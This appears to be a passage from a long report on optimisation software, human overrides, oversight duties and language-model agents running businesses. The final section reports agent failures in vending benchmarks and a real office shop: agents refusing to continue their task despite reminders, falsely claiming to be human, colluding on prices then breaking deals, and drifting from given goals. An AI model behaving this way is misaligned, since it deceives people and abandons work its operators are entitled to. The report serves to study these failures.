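The typical error is then about 8 units, compared with 20 if the shop uses only yesterday's sales and 15 if it uses the last 30 days.

Small changes in a model can also produce large changes in a plan. In the invented workshop with 100 staff hours and 80 machine hours, suppose product A's margin is now close to 60. If the software estimates it at 59, the best plan is 20 of A and 60 of B. At 61, the best plan is 50 of A and no B. In both cases the better plan earns only 30 a day more than the other. If the estimate moves around 60 from day to day, the optimiser may keep switching plans. If each changeover costs 200, recovering that cost would take almost a week. Including the changeover cost in the objective, or fixing the plan for a week at a time, would prevent the repeated switching.

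Retail forecasts offer some evidence that frequent retraining is unnecessary when demand is stable. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten types of model on about 28,000 daily sales records from Walmart and 15,000 weekly records from online sellers. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often reduced computing time by 75%. For most models, a year without retraining made forecasts of expected demand less than 5% worse. Forecasts of the range of likely demand, which shops use to set safety stock, worsened more with long gaps on the daily data. The study assumes that demand patterns do not change significantly, so it does not show how often to retrain during a shortage or after a new competitor arrives.

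In a companion study, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) measured how much the forecast for a given date changes each time the software recalculates it. Less frequent retraining usually left forecasts equally or more stable, and Zanotti suggests retraining every three to four weeks for daily data. The study did not test production plans or orders, which may be more sensitive. For example, the shop in the first section sets its stock target to cover three weeks of demand, so an accidental rise of 10 units in its weekly forecast would raise its next order by 30.

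### Safety margins

Even on the best update schedule, the optimiser works with an ageing model most of the time. Recalculating the plan from fresh measurements helps without a new model. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a cooling controller for server floors that recalculates its actions at every step, which reduces the effect of model errors and unexpected disturbances but requires more computation.

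Robust optimisation chooses a plan that remains possible over a range of conditions. Suppose a machine has 100 hours available and each job takes 5 hours, or 7 if something goes wrong. A plan with no margin contains 20 jobs, while one that allows 7 hours for every job contains 14.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a compromise in which the planner chooses how many uncertain quantities may take their worst values at once. If the plan must finish on time even when any five jobs are slow, it can contain 18 jobs, since 18 × 5 + 5 × 2 = 100. This protection removes two jobs from the plan instead of six. If each job has an independent 10% chance of being slow, the 18-job plan overruns less than 1% of the time, whereas the 20-job plan overruns 88% of the time.

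The independence assumption is often wrong when a model is out of date. If the machine has worn and every job now takes 7 hours, the 18 jobs need 126 hours, and the margin for five slow jobs is far too small. A margin based on day-to-day variation gives little protection against a change that slows every job at once.

The margin also depends on the updating schedule. Suppose wear reduces the workshop's machine time by 0.9 hours a day, and each machine hour is worth 20. To keep its plan feasible for $T$ days, the workshop must initially leave $0.9T$ hours unused. On average it wastes half of those hours, which costs $9T$ a day. If an update costs 900, the best interval is 10 days, with an initial margin of 9 hours. More frequent updates would allow a smaller margin. A constraint has to reserve these hours, because an optimiser will use up any slack to which its objective assigns no value.

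### Limits on each move

Limiting how far the optimiser may change a setting at once gives people time to notice a mistake, but it also delays good decisions. In the earlier reactor example, an error of $\delta$ degrees costs $2\delta^2$ an hour. If the software may move the temperature by only one degree an hour, it needs at least $\delta$ hours to correct that error, and the operation bears a shrinking cost until then.

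If the catalyst changes and the best temperature has moved by 6 degrees, the slow adjustment costs 110 in total. If the software wrongly recommends a 6-degree move and an operator notices after two hours, the limit reduces the loss from 144 to 10. On these figures, the limit reduces overall losses only if at least 45% of such large moves are mistakes. If a sudden 6-degree error could also cause a shutdown costing 10,000, a mistake rate of just over 1% would be enough to justify the limit. Limits on moves are therefore most useful where a bad decision could damage equipment or stop production.

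### Google's data-centre cooling

Google has used several of these protections together. In 2016, Google and its AI company, DeepMind, developed software that recommended cooling settings for data centres. DeepMind announced that it had cut the cooling bill by 40%, a figure that MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) repeats. Operators had to apply the recommendations themselves and told the developers that this took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controlled the cooling directly.

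Like the later chiller-plant system in the first section, it uses neural networks to choose new settings every five minutes. The software discards settings with low confidence estimates and checks the rest against operator-defined constraints. It then sends the chosen settings from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against a separate set of constraints.

If the AI system nevertheless breaks a safety constraint, control switches automatically to a neutral state. The transition is gradual to prevent sudden changes in the plant. Operators can also switch from AI control back to the site's ordinary rules at any time. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) explains that such rules make a good reference for learned controllers because data centre operators have relied on them for years and know that they keep computers at a suitable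 temperature.

Google also restricted the controller to a narrower range of settings, accepting smaller energy savings in return for safety. Gamble and Gao report that savings rose from 12% when direct control began to about 30% nine months later, and they attribute the increase to the growing amount of training data. They measured savings against the data centres' past performance, so changes in equipment or computing load may explain part of the improvement.

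The later trials with Trane were more rigorous because the researchers ran live A/B tests comparing the learned controller with the ordinary one. The savings were smaller, at 9% and 13%, but commercial buildings are also harder to cool efficiently because demand changes with the number of people inside.

Gamble and Gao report savings only up to July 2018, too early to show how the controller coped with years of wear and repairs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Trane trials as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre controller as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it isn't a form of predictive control.

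Google's safeguards protect against dangerous settings better than against wasteful ones. A stale model that uses too much energy but keeps every temperature within its limits would not trigger the automatic switch. The confidence check may also miss the problem, because networks trained on the same outdated data can make similar wrong predictions. Two sets of constraints also offer less protection if both rely on the same faulty sensor.

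A fallback can fail as well, as manual crew scheduling did at Southwest. Fallback rules that nobody has used for years may no longer suit the equipment, so operators need to run the plant on them from time to time, preferably when it is otherwise running normally.

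## When do people improve on the optimiser by stepping in?

A fallback rule works only for conditions that somebody foresaw, whereas a person can phone a supplier and learn that its factory has flooded. An override, a human decision that replaces or changes the optimiser's choice, can take such news into account, but it can also be based on a hunch or a reaction to one unusual week. A common hypothesis is therefore that overrides help when people know of a change that the system has no data on and hurt when they react to noise.

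If the same person makes both useful corrections and needless changes, the net effect depends on how often conditions change. Suppose a store manager reviews a demand forecast every week. In some weeks, a road closure or festival that the system has no data on adds an error of 30 units to the forecast, up or down, and she corrects it exactly. In the other weeks, she moves the forecast by 10 units for no good reason. By squared error, a standard measure of forecast quality, each good correction removes 900 and each needless change adds 100 on average.

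| Weeks with a hidden change | Error removed, per week | Error added, per week | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 45 | 95 | 50 worse |
| 1 in 10 | 90 | 90 | None |
| 1 in 5 | 180 | 80 | 100 better |

The manager is equally well informed in all three rows. A company that judges her by a quiet year may decide that her overrides do harm, and abolish them before a year when they would help. It would be better to discourage her needless changes, because her corrections without them reduce the error in every row.

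### Two experiments with car parts

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested overrides at an American car-parts retailer. The retailer's software flagged slow-selling products for removal from particular stores, and its buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. For a year, the company followed the software's recommendations for each product in a random 15% of the stores and the buyers' decisions in the rest. The trial covered more than 30,000 products, and the main analysis used the roughly 4,400 that the software had flagged in at least 30 stores.

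Following the buyers instead of the software lowered profit by 5.77% on average but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market, according to George Mason University (2021). The software had no sales history for these products, but buyers could ask suppliers, who see early demand because they also sell to the dealers that do warranty repairs. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers have such conversations all the time.

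The gain on new products was statistically clear in every version of the analysis, but the average loss was weaker when the researchers assumed that holding stock was expensive.

In a later experiment at a car-parts chain, human changes raised average profit by 4.92% compared with automation alone (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*). The experiment covered 17,476 products and let 24 buyers change the demand forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, which still made the stocking decisions. The result may differ from the earlier one because these buyers corrected an input and left the calculation to the software, while the earlier buyers vetoed its final decision. This explanation is a guess, since the two trials differ in other ways too.

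The paper's *Web Appendix* gives a condition for when such changes make a forecast more accurate. Let $\varepsilon$ be the algorithm's error and $\eta$ the buyer's change. The variance of the new error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon + \eta) = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_\eta^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon, \eta).$$

Any adjustment adds its own variance, $\sigma_\eta^2$. It reduces the variance of the forecast error only if it offsets enough of the algorithm's error, which requires $\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon, \eta)$ to be below $-\frac{1}{2}\sigma_\eta^2$. A buyer can therefore know something useful and still make the forecast worse. The store manager who meets a hidden change one week in ten is exactly at this limit, with a variance of 180 and a covariance of −90. The buyers' adjustments were well past it, with a variance of 2,361 and a covariance of −2,065, and reduced the variance of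 the error by 1,768.

New products again benefited most, with squared forecast error about 61% lower, while accuracy for established products hardly changed. The fifth of products that earned the most accounted for 97% of the net gain in profit, and the buyers' changes reduced profit on some low-margin products. Among established products, the buyers had changed about four forecasts in five whether the margin was high or low, so they stepped in almost as often where it did no good. They may have thought harder about products that earn more. Reviewing everything meant about 730 products per buyer, whereas reviewing only the top fifth would have meant about 146, with almost the same gain.

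### Discounts at Zalando

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer that employs three of the four researchers. Zalando's software sets a discount for each product in each country, and category managers can replace it with a larger one. The managers follow fashion trends closely but choose the same discount for every country.

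The first experiment covered only the half of the overrides that a forecast had rated worst. For 15 days, the company blocked a random selection of these overrides in a sample of about 33,000 products in 12 countries. Prices rose by 30% and revenue fell by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. That percentage is so large partly because some of these products would otherwise have sold at a loss.

The company then blocked overrides of every quality for 13 days, in an experiment with 650,000 products in eight countries. Among products with an override, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly on average. However, blocking the overrides that the forecast had rated above the median lowered profit.

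Zalando could tell good overrides from bad ones in advance by comparing the profit margins it expected from the manager's price and from the software's. Huelden and colleagues propose filtering overrides this way. They believe the good ones worked because a manager could make a large price change that the software's safety limits did not allow.

Such a filter carries a risk when conditions change, because it relies on the company's own demand forecasts. If a forecast has missed a sudden change in taste, the filter may reject the override that would correct it. The experiments took place during ordinary trading and did not test this. Two weeks is also too short to show what happens to unsold clothes, which may need a deeper discount at the end of the season.

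### Things the system never counted

People can also improve a plan when conditions have not changed, by accounting for something the optimiser leaves out. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 combinations of item and store in five supermarkets. Store managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The ordering system ignored the cost of unpacking goods and the extra sales from fuller shelves, but the managers appeared to allow for both.

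Van Donselaar and colleagues then built a rule from the managers' behaviour. It spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with about the same amount of stock. The study was not an experiment, so the managers' reasons had to be inferred from which products they moved. The finding still suggests that consistent overrides can reveal a cost missing from the objective.

Similar overrides can also result from bias. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes a field experiment in which managers delayed orders that the system recommended and rushed others that it did not, and suggests behavioural biases as an explanation. The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle* reports that grocery managers override recommended orders because they fear empty shelves. Whether that is a mistake depends on how costly the company considers an empty shelf compared with spoiled produce.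 Managers who deal with customers directly may consider it more costly than head office does.

Overrides can also show that an instruction is hard to follow. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers in Alibaba's warehouses departed from the software's instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing. Some packers knew a better solution, while others could not or would not carry out a complicated one.

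Sun and colleagues wrote a new algorithm that predicted which packages workers would move to a larger box and changed the packing instructions for those packages in advance. In a large randomised trial, switching to larger boxes fell from about 30% to 24% of these packages, and packing them took 4.5% less time. Alibaba gained by adapting the plan to its workers, which it would not have achieved by banning overrides or by allowing them all.

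### Adjusted forecasts

Forecast adjustments are easier to study than changes to orders or prices, because a company can compare the original and adjusted forecasts with the same sales. If it overrides an order, it never sees how the rejected order would have performed. The forecast comparison is still imperfect, because a higher forecast puts more stock on the shelf, which can raise recorded sales.

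*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with the outcomes. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Planners probably made many of the large changes because they had real new information, and many of the small ones because a number looked slightly wrong. Upward adjustments helped much less often than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were optimistic.

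The larger collection in Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), *Forecast value added in demand planning*, covers about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and is less encouraging about private information. Adjustments typically helped for only just over half of the products. The study found weak evidence that planners made good use of facts the algorithm lacked. They seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues. Franses and Legerstee (2009) reported that one pharmaceutical company adjusted about 90% of its forecasts, and it is hard to believe that planners had special information about so many.

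People can adjust a forecast badly even when they have relevant new information. In the experiments reported in *Use and misuse of information* (2016), forecasters knew which products were about to go on promotion and how much promotions had raised sales on average. They still underestimated the effect, because other details about the products distracted them from the average.

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that selective overrides at a large retailer improved forecasts when there was little history or much uncertainty, but could do harm when stakeholders put pressure on managers. Managers also may not concentrate their overrides where they can add most. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports that the odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one. If managers overrode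 half of the recommendations for five-year-old parts, they would override about 52% of those for brand-new parts.

People may also respond differently to the same error depending on what they think produced it. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a retailer that changed its forecasting system. Managers made larger adjustments after poor forecasts if they believed the forecasts came from AI. This might speed up their response to a stale model, but it could equally make them overreact to one unlucky week.

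### Did conditions change in these studies?

| Study | What the researchers compared | Nearest thing to changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Van Donselaar and colleagues | Managers' orders and the system's advice | Busy and quiet days |
| Fildes and colleagues (2009) | Adjusted and original forecasts | Exceptional events that planners expected |
| Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) | Buyers' vetoes and the software's choices, at random | New products |
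| Kesavan and colleagues (2025) | Forecasts with and without buyers' changes | New products |
| Huelden and colleagues | Allowed and blocked discounts, at random | Fashion trends, which they did not measure separately |
| Sun and colleagues | Two packing algorithms, at random | None |
| *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* | Managers' overrides and the model's forecasts | Periods of high uncertainty |

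None of these studies gives separate results for a sudden shortage, breakdown or wave of staff absence. The best evidence that people can supply what a model lacks comes from new products, which resemble such events because there is little relevant past data. Two field experiments had consistent results on this. But a buyer assessing a new brake pad has time to ring a supplier who knows the answer, while in a storm the people who would normally know may also lack the information.

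The other half of the hypothesis, that people do harm when they react to noise, fits the small forecast adjustments and the low-margin car parts. But the buyers may instead have had useful information about those parts and not bothered to use it. The supermarket managers do not fit the hypothesis, because they improved on the system without knowing of any change.

### Asking people only for what the software lacks

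A company can improve overrides by changing the question it asks people. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) compared asking people for their own forecast with asking them how much the algorithm should adjust for information it does not use.

Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 500 units, and a manager knows that a rival's closure will add 80. If the company asks for her full forecast, she also has to estimate ordinary sales. She guesses 465, adds 80 and answers 545. The company can't tell that her answer combines the extra 80 sales with a 35-unit underestimate of ordinary sales. If it asks only how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast, she answers 80 and the forecast becomes 580.

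Ibrahim and colleagues prove that asking people for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions when they make random errors, but makes no difference when they forecast with perfect consistency. The advantage shrinks if people are also erratic about their private information. Experiments with students and online workers supported the theory, but the researchers did not test it in a working company.

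Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that people who see an algorithm's forecast also tend to average it with their own, using the same weights whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. They therefore adjust the forecast too little when they have useful information and too much when they don't. Suppose the algorithm predicts demand of 100 and a manager always orders the midpoint between its forecast and her own. If she knows that a festival will raise demand to 200, she orders 150 and runs out. If she has only a vague feeling that demand will be 120, she orders 110 when 100 would have been better.

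In an online experiment with 20 products, this habit raised prediction errors by 20% to 61%. Telling participants which facts the algorithm used reduced errors by 25%, and training them to depart from it only because of private information reduced errors by 34%. An operator could apply the same idea with little effort, for example by showing "lead time used: two weeks" beside each recommended order. A buyer who has just heard that deliveries now take four weeks would immediately see which figure to correct.

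### Why people may fail when they are most needed

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial operators, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can leave people with the hardest part of a job and make them worse at it. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators to watch the system and take over if it fails. But skills fade without use, so an operator who has watched for years may be slow and clumsy when she takes over. By then something has already gone wrong, and the job needs more skill than usual.

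A person who runs a process by hand remembers what has just happened and has an idea of what will happen next. An operator who has only been watching has to work this out before acting, and an emergency may leave no time for it. Watching is also difficult, because people cannot pay close attention for long to a screen on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge also warned that a good automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

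Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, and she argued her case without measuring how well people replace modern optimisers. Southwest's manual crew matching fits her account, although a shortage of staff probably mattered at least as much as a lack of practice.

A disruption also produces too many decisions at once. Suppose a planner normally deals with 20 unusual orders a day and spends ten minutes on each, which takes a little over three hours. If a port closes and 200 orders need attention, the same care would take 33 hours. To finish in a working day, she would have to spend about two minutes on each, which would leave no time for the calls to suppliers that made her overrides valuable. The field experiments with car parts may therefore be a poor guide to how well the same buyers would do in a crisis.

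More practice helps with only some of this. A planner who places a few orders by hand every week will keep her skill, but she cannot do 33 hours of work in a day. The company also needs extra people it can call in, or a rule for which orders to ignore. Managers have the fewest reasons to pay for training when an automated system rarely needs anybody to step in, but Bainbridge concluded that these systems, the most successful ones, may require the greatest investment in it.

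### Approving, supervising, changing the objective and stopping

"Human oversight" can mean several different jobs, and a person who is good at one may lack the information or authority for another.

| Intervention | Information needed | Authority needed | Manual capacity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The recommendation, the facts behind it and any recent news | To change or reject that action | Enough people to check every action in time |
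| Supervising patterns | Errors, overrides and results by product, supplier or shift | To investigate and correct a model or a record | A few people who can follow up problems |
| Changing the objective | Effects the optimiser does not count, such as complaints or tired staff | To decide what the company should give up, and for what | Little, apart from time to test the new weights |
| Stopping the system | Signs that its decisions are unusable, and whether the fallback works | To act without waiting for permission | Enough people or simple rules to keep the operation running |

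Suppose an optimiser places 5,000 orders a day. At 30 seconds each, approving them would take almost 42 hours, which is a day's work for more than five full-time employees. If one supplier's lead time has doubled, its 300 orders will all be too small, but each may look reasonable on its own. Somebody who compares shortages across suppliers can find the problem quickly and fix it by correcting one number, the supplier's lead time.

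When there are too many actions to review individually, formal approval can become a check on overall patterns. At Zalando, category managers propose discounts, and a pricing manager approves or rejects them in batches that can contain thousands of products, checking only whether the overall level of discount suits the country. This may be sensible, as long as nobody believes that a second person has examined each price.

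If the company's priorities have changed, people need to change the optimiser's objective, because approving orders or correcting a lead time won't help. In the earlier warehouse example, where the penalty for a late order was far too low, a supervisor could either change the penalty once or override 1,000 decisions to delay orders. Changing the penalty is quicker, but it affects every later decision, so someone accountable for the extra shipping costs should make the change. INFORMS's *Why Supply Chains Still Need Humans in the AI Era* similarly argues that people have to define sustainability objectives, because algorithms cannot set them on their own.

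Stopping a system often takes less knowledge than correcting it. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook whose price reached $23 million because software set prices automatically by tracking competitors. A person can see that the software should stop without knowing what the book is worth.

Manual capacity limits how much work people can take over when the optimiser is off. If the company with 5,000 daily orders switches everything off, and two planners can each place 40 orders an hour, they will finish 640 in an eight-hour day, or about one in eight. They could handle the 300 orders from the affected supplier in less than four hours. A switch that stops the optimiser for one supplier, product group or airport may therefore be more useful than one that stops it entirely. People also need to know when they may use the switch, and a night-shift operator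 needs the authority to use it without first reaching a director by phone.

### What override records can reveal

A company can learn from overrides if it records what the optimiser recommended, what the person did instead, when and why, and what happened afterwards. Storing the main inputs behind the recommendation, such as the lead time or staff hours, also helps. Free-text reasons like "looked too low" are of little use, so a short list of causes to choose from, with space for details, would probably work better.

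One useful sign is a run of overrides in the same direction. Suppose planners change 20 orders from one supplier in a week and raise 18 of them. If they were normally as likely to lower an order as to raise it, they would raise 18 or more by chance in only about one such week in 5,000. If they normally raise 70% of the orders they change, this would happen in about one week in 28. Given the optimism that Fildes and colleagues found, a company should compare each week with its own usual pattern, which a CUSUM chart could do automatically.

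The reasons planners give for overriding the optimiser can help identify which part of it is out of date. If they keep writing "supplier slower than shown", the lead time in the model is probably wrong. Repeated notes of "crew not there" suggest that the state data is stale. If planners accept the forecast but keep choosing the more expensive option, they may disagree with the objective. The last case needs care, because a planner may be protecting customers or only protecting herself from complaints.

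Records can also show whether people have information that the model lacks. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) ask whether human judgement can distinguish between cases that look the same to an algorithm. For example, software might have the same inputs for 40 shops and predict sales of 100 for each. Managers raise the forecast for 20 of them. If those 20 shops then sell 130 on average and the others sell 100, the managers knew something that is missing from the model, and it is worth finding out what. If both groups average 100, the adjustments were noise.

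When people override a recommended order or price, the company doesn't see what the recommendation would have achieved. It can fill part of this gap by following a random share of the recommendations that people wanted to override, as the car-parts retailer and Zalando did. It should do so only where a mistake would do little harm, which rules out areas such as crew scheduling, where mistakes affect passengers.

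Good overrides can hide a stale model. Suppose a planner knows that a supplier now takes four weeks to deliver, and raises every order to compensate without updating the lead time in the system. No shortage appears in the results, so the wrong lead time goes unnoticed until the planner goes on holiday and nobody adjusts the orders. The company would find it earlier if it treated overrides as errors to explain, even when they worked.

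The opposite danger is that an override becomes permanent. If a planner doubles orders because a bridge is closed, and the software learns to copy her, it may keep doubling them after the bridge reopens. An expiry date on each override would force somebody to check whether the reason still applies.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice anomalies, override their output and stop them. Companies that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor how the systems work. If a company has reason to think a system poses a serious risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Providers must also collect evidence about how a system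 performs once it is in service.

The EU has postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts.

Many operational optimisers fall outside the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Act's high-risk list does not include ordering stock, discounting shoes or choosing the most profitable temperature for a reactor. A fixed formula that people wrote themselves, such as an order-up-to rule, may not even count as an AI system. However, software that helps run an electricity, gas, water or heating network can be high-risk if it is a safety component.

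Staff scheduling is harder to classify because the list includes systems that allocate work based on individual behaviour or personal traits. A scheduler that gives the best shifts to the fastest workers would probably be high-risk, but one that considers only qualifications, location and legal working hours probably would not.

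## Do language-model agents adapt better to changed conditions?

A buyer who hears that deliveries now take four weeks can correct the lead time the same day. A conventional optimiser keeps using the old figure until somebody changes it or enough late deliveries set off an alarm. Language-model agents might do better because they can read such news themselves. An agent uses a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to choose an action, such as sending an email or placing an order. The model receives the result as text, then chooses the next action, and the cycle repeats. Researchers have tested agents in simulated businesses, and some companies use them in real ones.

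### What an agent gains by reading

The shop in the first stock-ordering example had a stock target of 360 units, based on a two-week lead time. If the supplier emails that a flood will increase the lead time to four weeks until March, an agent can raise the target to 560 that morning and lower it again in March. This requires no retraining, because the email becomes part of the text the language model uses to choose its next action.

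An agent can also handle events that the software's designers didn't plan for. For example, the supplier might offer to send half the order from another warehouse at a higher price. An order-up-to rule has no way to evaluate such an offer, but an agent can compare the costs and reply.

A language model's parameters normally stay the same during a run, so everything the agent has learned about the business is in its recent messages, its notes and the records it can look up. A note that deliveries take four weeks becomes a stale model when the factory reopens, and a note of this morning's stock may be a stale state by lunchtime. An agent that does not check its notes against current records can act on outdated information, just as a conventional optimiser does.

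### Deliveries that had not arrived

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested whether agents could run a simulated vending machine for months. Both work at Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers online, orders by email and sets prices, while a second agent does physical jobs such as filling the machine. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies.

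A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its history, but it can save unlimited notes. Its score is its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold goods. Backlund and Petersson ran each language model five times and had one person do the same task once, for five hours.

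| | Average final worth | Worst run | Units sold, worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

These language models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. The failures are more useful, because many began with the same small mistake. After placing an order, the agent received a confirmation with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived and told the second agent to fill the machine. The goods sometimes came later in the day, so the second agent reported an error. Checking the stock again that evening would have solved the problem.

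In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted goods as stock before they had arrived. It announced that the business had closed, then tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and then spent weeks accusing the supplier of keeping its money. Only Haiku's record was a stale state, since it had been correct at first, while Sonnet's was never correct. An ordinary stock system avoids Sonnet's mistake if it adds goods to stock only when somebody records their arrival.

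A lack of memory does not seem to explain the failures. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its 30,000-token memory filled up, and across the language models, the day the memory filled up had almost no correlation with the day sales stopped. Sonnet also wrote long daily summaries in its notes but never reread them.

In the best run, where nothing went wrong, Sonnet tracked the average sales of each product and worked out that weekends were busier, which the person had missed. However, the weekend pattern was there from the start, so Sonnet was learning about a stable business rather than adapting to a change.

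### Harder tests and newer language models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *Vending-Bench 2* that Andon Labs's second version of the simulation lasts a simulated year and adds late and failed deliveries, hostile suppliers and customers who demand refunds. The score is the average money balance at the end of five runs. Andon Labs estimates by calculation, rather than from a person's attempt, that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

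In a test reported in August 2026, three agents ran competing vending machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Competition can reduce what each machine earns, so the $11,182 is not directly comparable with the $63,000 or with the scores from 2025.

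A newer language model does not always do better. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* reported that Opus 4.8 did much worse on the vending task than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. A later post, copied on the website Backlist, gives poor resistance to adversarial agents as one reason.

That weakness matters when conditions change, because an agent that can use a supplier's honest warning can also be misled by a false one. A supplier might write that deliveries will take four weeks unless the shop pays for priority service. An optimiser with a manually entered lead time would ignore the email, which would protect the shop from a false warning but leave it planning with the wrong lead time if the warning were true.

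### A small shop in an office

Andon Labs also worked with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on a real shop. In *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, managing the stock and setting the prices. The store, which consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment, lost money. Anthropic reports that employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

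In the second phase, Anthropic used newer versions of Claude and gave the agent better access to stock records, a customer database and web search. It also added another agent as "chief executive" to set goals and approve strategies. The Decoder reports that the shop became profitable and largely stopped having weeks with negative margins. The business remained small even after it expanded to three locations. AllMind's *Project Vend*, a summary of the second phase, reports $2,649 towards a quarterly target of $15,000.

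Anthropic changed the language model, the tools and the management structure at the same time, so the improvement could have come from any of them. Better stock records alone might prevent some of the delivery mistakes seen in the simulation. The shop also had no conventional ordering system to compare the agent with, and its best-known losses came from customers testing the agent, not from a change in supply.

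### Agents that phone the carrier

C.H. Robinson, an American company that arranges freight transport, uses agents on a much larger scale. Some deal with missed pickups in less-than-truckload shipping, where one truck carries goods for up to 20 customers. Slides that C.H. Robinson (2026) presented in May show an agent calling a carrier to ask whether it collected a shipment the day before. If the carrier says the product was not ready, the software determines the next step, and people handle the exceptions.

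This is a promising use of an agent because an optimiser cannot plan around a late pallet until somebody finds out about it. The delay is not recorded in any database, so here the agent calls to ask.

The evidence on performance comes from CH Robinson. Rogerson (2026), in *AI helps CH Robinson avoid missed pickups*, repeats the company's claims that its agents have automated 95% of checks on missed pickups, save more than 350 hours of manual work a day, and have cut return trips by 42%. Carriers also use the data the agents collect to improve their schedules, which may explain part of the reduction in return trips.

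Another C.H. Robinson system, the Planner, manages whole shipments. According to a company executive in FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson’s next AI step*, it runs 92% of shipments autonomously for customers who outsource their logistics management. In 2026 the company added the Lean AI Engineer, which continually audits a customer's supply chain for problems and inefficiencies so that it can design and carry out fixes. It is therefore meant to change how the work is done as well as do it.

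The 92% figure does not show how well the Planner handles disruption. If 8% of shipments run into trouble, a system could reach 92% by passing all of them to a person and handling only the rest. C.H. Robinson also says its analysis of two older agents, covering January 2024 to January 2026, found statistically significant relationships between AI use and better operations. Such relationships would appear even if the agents made no difference, provided staff gave them the simpler loads.

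### When the agent's own goal changes

Agents can suffer from goal drift as well as objective drift. If an agent keeps cutting shipping costs during a shortage, when the company would now rather pay for speed, this is a case of objective drift, because the agent is still following its instructions. Goal drift occurs if the agent starts spending freely to please customers while the company still wants low costs.

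In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to competing goals. Some exchanges were longer than 100,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted so little that the researchers considered their test too simple to measure how susceptible such a model is, and they recommend longer and more complex tasks. They tested only fairly simple agents, and only goals given in instructions, not goals acquired in training.

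In the vending simulation, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned its goal because of a mistake about a delivery, not because of a competing goal. It declared the business closed and refused to continue despite repeated reminders from the software. An agent that resists one kind of pressure may therefore still give up its task for another reason, and a disruption creates many opportunities for such mistakes.

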